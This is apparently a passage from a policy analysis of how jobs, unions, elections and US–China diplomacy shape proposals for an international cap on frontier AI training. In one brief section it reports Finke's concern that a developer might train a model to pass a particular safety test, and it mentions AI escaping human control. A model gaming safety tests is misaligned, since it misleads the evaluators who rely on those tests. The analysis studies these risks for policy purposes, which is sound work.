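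Furman's 92% figure overstates how much growth a limit on AI would have prevented, partly because it includes spending on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $40 million because statisticians subtract the imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, later estimated that AI investment contributed close to zero to growth in 2025, largely because so much of the equipment came from abroad. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow, perhaps enough to replace about half of what AI added.

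By comparison, the roughly 190,000 people who build data centres are about one in 800 employed Americans. The number of jobs in building AI would give a president little reason to treat the industry as vital to the economy, but share prices or Furman's calculation, even if it was too high, would give a much stronger one.

Some of the concern about growth may still be a concern about jobs. If a training cap caused AI shares to collapse, people whose retirement accounts had shrunk would spend less, and restaurants would need fewer waiters. A politician might be thinking of those waiters when talking about the stock market. But this worry differs from the one that mattered with coal, because the waiters don't know that their jobs depend on Nvidia's share price, and no union represents them in the debate about AI.

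### Money in the elections

Politicians might also oppose limits because of industry money. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, more than any individual donor had ever given in a single American election, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The money went to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI. He spent $224 million in Texas, where both of his preferred candidates lost, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, published by an outlet that campaigns against the data centre boom.

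Much of Musk's money may have had nothing to do with limits on AI. He owns a rocket company and a car company that also depend on government decisions, and in September he had agreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

Other AI money went to both sides. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who helped propose a ceiling on AI's abilities a year later. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These are early campaign figures, so the final totals were probably higher.

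Companies also spent heavily against local limits on data centres. Data Center Resistance, a group that supports such limits, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group benefits from looking outmatched, so its ratio may be too high. But if it is roughly right, the companies' spending achieved very little.

### What voters decided in November

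On 3 November, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favored limits or new requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia tally for the whole year in which limits won 46 of 47 decided measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects.

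Many of the measures were milder than a ban. Some applied only to facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, and others paused construction for 180 days. Voters in a Kansas community approved a stricter measure, a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

The votes came from a small and unusual part of the country. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. If 100 million people voted in the midterms, fewer than three in a thousand voted on these measures. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so they tended to appear in towns where opponents had already organised.

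National exit polls nevertheless found the same hostility to data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. Crowell & Moring describe the combined 56% as voters who gave that importance to "AI and data centers", a broader category that could include concerns about electricity bills, chatbots or AI ending the world. None of the reported results shows how voters felt about a cap on training.

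Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their anger about energy prices. A national survey of 1,000 adults from August gives his explanation only limited support. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that when the survey asked people to explain their views of data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers, which may include some fear of losing work, but jobs were not among the main answers.

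AI was also not the main reason the Democrats won. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. From the exit polls, CBS News (2026) attributed the result mostly to the economy, the cost of living and disapproval of Trump. But the August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. That could mean the issue won votes, or that people who had already turned against Trump also opposed an industry he promoted.

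### Limits in places where the builders work

Local votes around Columbus, Ohio, seem to contradict the claim that jobs prevent limits on frontier AI. Unions estimate that data centres provide much of the building trades' work there. Yet in Sunbury, a small city north of Columbus, more than 78% of voters supported a ban on data centres larger than 25 megawatts, which blocked a $2 billion Amazon project. In Granville, to the east, more than 82% approved a ban on all data centre construction. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports both results.

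However, a town vote gives builders little influence. The people who live next to the site would hear the noise and can all vote, but the electricians who would wire the building live across the region, and most of them can't. So the residents were the concentrated interest in Sunbury. The electricians may also have lost little work to the ban, since Amazon could build in another town within driving distance. They would have more reason to fight a state or national limit.

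State decisions are a better test, and two large states have restricted data centres. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new permits although contractors and a local electricians' leader opposed a moratorium, but she avoided some of the conflict by exempting sites that already had permits. Texas had overtaken Virginia in data centre growth by August, according to Slade and colleagues, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make it the "epicenter of AI development". He then announced a halt to new permits, though Nazzaro and Frazin report that the state continued to issue some. Abbott's change of mind is weaker evidence about unions than Hochul's order, because few Texan workers belong to one.

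Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants a full moratorium. Ohio elected a governor who supports one too, and it returned Sherrod Brown to the Senate. Brown has been an ally of the unions for decades, but he campaigned against data centres in a state where they provide a lot of union work. He seems to have judged that angry residents mattered more to his election than the builders did.

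All these limits apply to buildings, and there is less evidence about limits on AI development. In Michigan, however, William Lawrence won a seat in the House after opposing local data centres and calling for a pause on AI development. His victory shows that a candidate could call for a pause and win in a state where the building trades have a labour agreement with OpenAI, but it doesn't show that voters chose him because he called for one.

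### What a vote in the new Congress could reveal

Jobs do not appear to be the main obstacle to a federal limit on frontier development so far. The most powerful opponents talk about China, growth and whether the danger is real, and no union appears to have campaigned publicly against the three bills. Jobs matter more in the debate over a nationwide halt to data centre construction, which the building trades have campaigned hard against. Even there, most legislators had other reasons to oppose the moratorium bill, so it would probably have failed without the unions' opposition.

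In 2026 Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and mostly wanted to support innovation, and Trump could veto any bill they passed. A strict limit would have failed even with the unions' support, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much power the unions would have if the other objections disappeared.

The new Congress will be a better test because unions have more influence among Democrats, who will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would still have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 290 representatives and 67 senators, up to 31 more representatives and 11 more senators than they will have.

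The Democrats are not united either. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal data centre moratorium, less than a tenth of the 535 members. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would change federal permitting and protect households from the cost of powering data centres. It would not stop construction, so a senator could vote for it without choosing between angry residents and the building trades.

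A vote on a training cap would force senators to make more of that choice. If jobs mattered, Democrats from Ohio and Virginia, where many people build data centres, should be less willing to support the cap than Democrats from elsewhere. Amendments could help separate concern about jobs from concern about China. A senator who would accept the cap once China adopted one may be worried about China, although the Kyoto debate showed that legislators can also use such a condition to hide other motives. If a senator switched to supporting the cap when the bill guaranteed other work for the builders, that would be clearer evidence that jobs had been his concern.

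## How job politics would affect an international agreement

An American president who wanted a joint cap on training computation would have to persuade China's leaders, and then people at home, to accept it. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and each needs the approval of domestic ratifiers at the other. The ratifiers may be senators who vote on a treaty, but Putnam also counted groups without a formal vote, such as a union that could obstruct the agreement later.

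A country's win-set is the set of agreements that its ratifiers would approve. Countries can ratify an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. According to Putnam, the size of a win-set depends on what the ratifiers would gain or lose compared with having no agreement, how many of them must approve, and what the negotiators do to win them over.

### How job concerns change a win-set

Suppose the United States and China negotiate only over how high to set the cap, expressed as a percentage of the computation in the largest training run so far. American ratifiers would approve anything from 20% to 100%, because they think a stricter cap would slow growth too much and a looser one would achieve nothing. China trains smaller models and wants the cap to restrict the Americans, so its leaders would approve anything from 10% to 50%. The table shows how American job politics could change the range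 of possible agreements.

| What happens in the United States | American win-set | Chinese win-set | Caps both would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20–100% | 10–50% | 20–50% |
| Builders persuade senators to reject any cap below 60% | 60–100% | 10–50% | None |
| Builders persuade senators to reject any cap below 40% | 40–100% | 10–50% | 40–50% |
| Workers who fear displacement persuade senators to accept a stricter cap | 10–100% | 10–50% | 10–50% |

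In the second row, the builders prevent an agreement. In the third, their opposition helps the American negotiator. She can truthfully tell her Chinese counterpart that she would accept 30% but the Senate wouldn't, so China has to agree to at least 40%. Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had observed that a negotiator constrained by domestic politics can get better terms abroad.

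Negotiators who use this tactic are tempted to exaggerate the opposition at home. An American negotiator who claimed that the Senate would reject anything below 60%, when the true figure was 40%, might end talks that could have succeeded. Chinese officials could check her claim against the unions' public statements and the senators' votes. They could not easily use the same tactic, because China's legislature doesn't reject what the party leadership has agreed to. Putnam noted that leaders free of domestic pressure have larger win-sets but bargain from a weaker position.

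A negotiator can also sign an agreement that her own country won't ratify, as Clinton's did at Kyoto. Putnam called this involuntary defection, because the government wants to keep its promise but can't get the approval it needs at home. Other governments then have less reason to make concessions the next time.

The last row of the table depends on people within a country disagreeing about AI, and Putnam thought this kind of disagreement could help negotiators. On some issues, people at home share a goal and differ only over how far to go. When they disagree about the goal itself, a foreign demand may suit some of them. For example, a strict training cap that China wanted might suit American translators, who would then be allies of the Chinese negotiator on that point. But few American workers are asking for a training cap, so the last row is hypothetical.

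### What a joint cap would leave for ratifiers to object to

Under a joint cap, exporters no longer have to fear that foreign rivals will buy better models, so they stop opposing limits. This widens the range of agreements that could win domestic approval (the win-set), but shareholders and the builders, who are the best-organised opponents, still have reason to object.

Even the exporters would support a joint cap only if they believed that the other side was complying. A machine-tool maker who suspected that a Chinese competitor was using a secret model would object to a joint cap almost as strongly as to a national one. Weaker inspections would therefore allow the cap's opponents to plausibly predict more job losses.

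The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties gives the builders power out of proportion to their numbers. If every senator voted, the 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to approve a treaty, or 16 if five Democrats from states with many data centres voted against it. A president could avoid the rule by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement. But Congress would probably still need to pass a law to stop private companies from training models, and a later president could withdraw from the agreement.

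A negotiator can also win votes with something unrelated to AI. Before meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* thought such a deal could help Trump in farm states after his party's midterm losses. A treaty would need votes from Republican senators, some of whom represent those states. Crop sales might therefore help get a training cap ratified, although they would not create work for electricians.

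### Job interests in China, Europe and India

China's leaders both promote AI and worry about unemployment. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government set a target of more than 70% for the use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, but also told officials to assess the risks to employment. That month, the unemployment rate among 16-to-24-year-olds who were not students was 18.9%.

Chinese tribunals have made it harder for employers to dismiss people on the grounds that AI can do their work. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand. His employer automated the work, closed his department and dismissed him under a legal clause that permits dismissal after a major change in circumstances. The arbitrators ruled that the company had chosen to adopt AI and that the company couldn't pass the risk on to an employee. In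 the spring of 2026 a court in Hangzhou publicised a similar ruling about a worker who had refused to move to a job that paid 40% less.

These rulings limit deployment. They let China's leaders promote AI while employers bear some of the cost, so they aren't evidence that China would accept a training cap to save jobs.

A cap would threaten Chinese jobs in building AI too. In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because China was trying to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But China bans independent unions, so nobody there could campaign against a cap the way the American electricians' union campaigned against construction bans. Chinese workers influence the win-set mainly because their leaders fear unrest.

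The European Union has few frontier laboratories. Many of its jobs in building AI are at suppliers such as ASML, a Dutch company with more than 40,000 employees that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. Like the AFL-CIO, European unions have concentrated on employers. Since 2022, their confederation has asked for an EU law to keep humans in control of workplace decisions made with the help of algorithms. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose such rules.

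European governments have moved the other way. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes a shift in the EU from safety towards competitiveness, driven partly by industry pressure and the desire for growth. France and Germany had already lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for general-purpose models because they feared the rules would hurt their own companies. Yet a joint cap could suit a German machine-tool maker. As long as it could keep buying existing models, its American rivals could not pull ahead by using better ones.

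India's stake in jobs is the most unusual of the four. Its technology industry employs about 5.8 million people, according to the trade body Nasscom, and earns most of its revenue abroad. In July 2025 the industry's largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI. That October a government think tank, NITI Aayog, warned that employment in technology services, which it defined more broadly than Nasscom does, could fall from at least 7.5 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. It also said India could create up to 4 million new jobs if it adapted.

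If a company in Ohio replaces an Indian call centre with AI, India can't save the jobs by regulating Indian employers, because the company adopting the AI is abroad. A cap on the next generation of models would slow this kind of replacement, even if only the United States and China signed. On jobs alone, India might therefore have more reason than any other country to welcome a cap, while also having the least need to join it.

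The Indian government's stated priorities are different. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes India and much of the Global South as concerned with who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. Chatham House reports the same priority among developing countries. One reason may be that technology workers are only about 1% of India's workforce, and the government hopes AI will help the rest. Another may be that today's models can already do much call-centre work, so a cap would come too late to protect those jobs.

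### What people in seven countries told a survey

Governments that negotiated a cap would have to persuade their publics to accept it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. National averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, with the United States at 5.4.

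Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature matters. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

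Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A cap would depend most on China and the United States. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance.

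Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation did not differ significantly by occupation, and they infer that many groups share the concern about losing jobs to AI. But their occupational groups were too broad to reveal a conflict over a cap. They put all manual workers in one group, including both electricians who wire data centres and warehouse workers who fear losing their jobs to robots.

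None of the proposals was a training cap, and none mentioned drawbacks, so respondents could choose safety without accepting job losses or slower growth. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, although the results were much the same among those who passed. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that people in these countries would not reject an agreement out of hand, but weak evidence that they would still support one after unions and companies had explained its drawbacks.

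Legislators may also be less enthusiastic than voters about an agreement. Respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation by a margin about 8.5 percentage points smaller than that of respondents with none of these. Most of the people who would ratify an agreement belong to the first group.

### Pressure to relax the cap after signature

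Job politics would continue after ratification, because unions, companies and voters could press their governments to loosen the agreed cap on AI training or leave the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a training cap agreed between China and the NATO countries might end. He calls a rule for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and he looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. None of the agreements specified what it had to achieve before it could end. They mostly said how a dissatisfied country could leave.

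One possible condition for lifting the cap is that a council of experts finds the risk of catastrophe low enough. Finke points out that a government might disagree with the council because they weigh mass unemployment differently against dangers such as AI escaping human control. India, for example, might want to keep the cap after the experts declared new models safe, to protect its call-centre workers. An American government facing thousands of idle builders might want to lift it before the experts were satisfied.

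A condition based on unemployment itself would be difficult to write. If the cap stayed in place until unemployment fell below 5% in every member country, anyone could check the figure, but a recession unrelated to AI could keep the cap in place for years. Low unemployment would also be a poor guide to how the next model might affect jobs. Finke suggests that an agreement could instead require governments to submit plans for handling advanced AI's domestic effects, which might include rapid job displacement. That would make them think about the problem, though they could submit a good plan and never fund it.

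Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever condition the agreement sets, regardless of its purpose. If the condition were that testers failed to make a model produce harmful answers, a developer might train the model to pass that particular test. Builders would have reason to support the developer, because their next project could depend on the result. Finke also warns that others, such as a translators' union, might try to keep a cap that was no longer needed.

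Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the relaxation conditions. If governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

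Such a quick exit also suits a government under pressure over jobs, which could announce its withdrawal soon after a bad unemployment report and be free of the cap before the next election. Finke has foreign competitors in mind when he writes of extraordinary events, but a government might claim that mass unemployment was one, and the other members could not easily prove it wrong.

### How unemployment would change the pressure to leave

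Rising unemployment could strengthen either side, depending on what people blamed for it. If they blamed existing AI models, they might want to keep the cap so that stronger models didn't make things worse, or they might decide that the cap had failed. If they blamed the cap, perhaps because AI investment had collapsed, they would want their government to leave the agreement.

Supporters of the cap would be at a disadvantage in that argument because its harms would come sooner and be easier to see than its benefits. Data centre projects would stop within months, while the job displacement that the cap prevented might have taken years to happen.

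If everyone who builds American data centres lost their job and found no other, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. A president might therefore ignore a slump in Columbus while still responding to a fall in the stock market.

Falling unemployment would make it easier for a country to stay in the agreement, because idle builders could find other work. But it would also weaken the fear of displacement that had led some workers to support the cap, and companies could argue that the economy was strong enough to absorb the effects of better models.

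Concerns about jobs can lead a government to leave an agreement even when unemployment is low. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, when American unemployment was about 4.3%. He cited an estimate that the agreement could eliminate 2.7 million American jobs by 2025. His successor rejoined, and Trump later withdrew again. The forecast was useful to him although few Americans could have named a job already lost because of the agreement. A training cap would be more vulnerable to the same argument, because some of the job losses it caused would be real and immediate.

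### Whether better terms could answer job concerns

Shared access to existing models would address the exporters' fears and the demands of countries such as India. Scher and colleagues propose rewarding countries that join with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The promise would have to bind the countries that own the models, but current American policy is to restrict access further. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. After this and the suspension of Anthropic's models in the summer, an Indian company would want more than a general assurance.

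Access would also speed up the displacement of workers by existing models, so a government that gained exporters' support through it could lose some support among translators. The electrician might benefit a little, since wider use of existing models would require more data centres to run them.

Compensation is the most direct answer to construction workers' losses, but it would widen the range of agreements that could win approval in the United States only if the unions trusted Congress to keep paying. An international agreement could help slightly by making the payments a condition of membership. Countries could also pay one another, as they did through a fund for developing countries that helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, but such a fund would not compensate electricians in Ohio.

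A fixed review date gives builders reason to think the halt may be temporary, and it could even keep some of them at work. A company that expected the cap to end after five years would have reason to start its next data centre in the fourth year. Finke regards this as a weakness, because developers who prepare for the end of a cap can grow very quickly once it lapses. He also expects interested groups to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. The cap is therefore harder to renew with a review date, even though the review makes it easier to ratify. Finke's version seems particularly easy to end, because an extension needs the governments to agree and a government that wants the cap to lapse can refuse.

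### The case that security matters more than jobs

Some analysts think that no concession on jobs would produce a binding agreement, because the real obstacle is distrust between the United States and China. McBride and Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that rivals would use any limit on American AI to catch up or pull ahead, and that governments break such promises when their security or prosperity is threatened. They think inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Checking an AI agreement would probably require access to models, data and code that companies and governments would refuse to give.

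Chatham House writes that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. It argues that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis.

The objection about inspections is weaker for a training cap than for rules about what models can do. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors track and monitor chips, which are expensive and specialised, and frontier training requires thousands of them. Inspectors would still have to check whether a data centre was training a model or only running one, but that might reveal less than access to the model itself.

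Americans might still distrust China even if inspections worked well. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She adds that tests have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is winning. If she is right, senators might reject a joint cap out of fear of a secret Chinese project, even if every union supported the cap.

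The talks between the American and Chinese governments so far fit the sceptics' account better than an account based on jobs. The two sides' teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

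Bessent set out the agenda on 10 November. The US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these topics concerns employment or would limit training. The GCSP article says governments increasingly agree on four dangers (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control), but it does not list unemployment as one of them.

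When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead in that competition.

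The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and told communities not to "shut them off". The two promises are compatible unless the guardrails reduce demand for data centres. A strict training cap might do so, and he would then have to choose between them.

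Trump also said he would accept selling China no chips at all, although he noted China would then make its own. This is some evidence that he would give up sales, and the jobs that depend on them, for security.

The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. By late November neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Their armed forces were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes slow progress amid disagreements within the American administration. Neither measure would take contracts away from electricians, so concern about jobs can't explain the two governments' difficulties.
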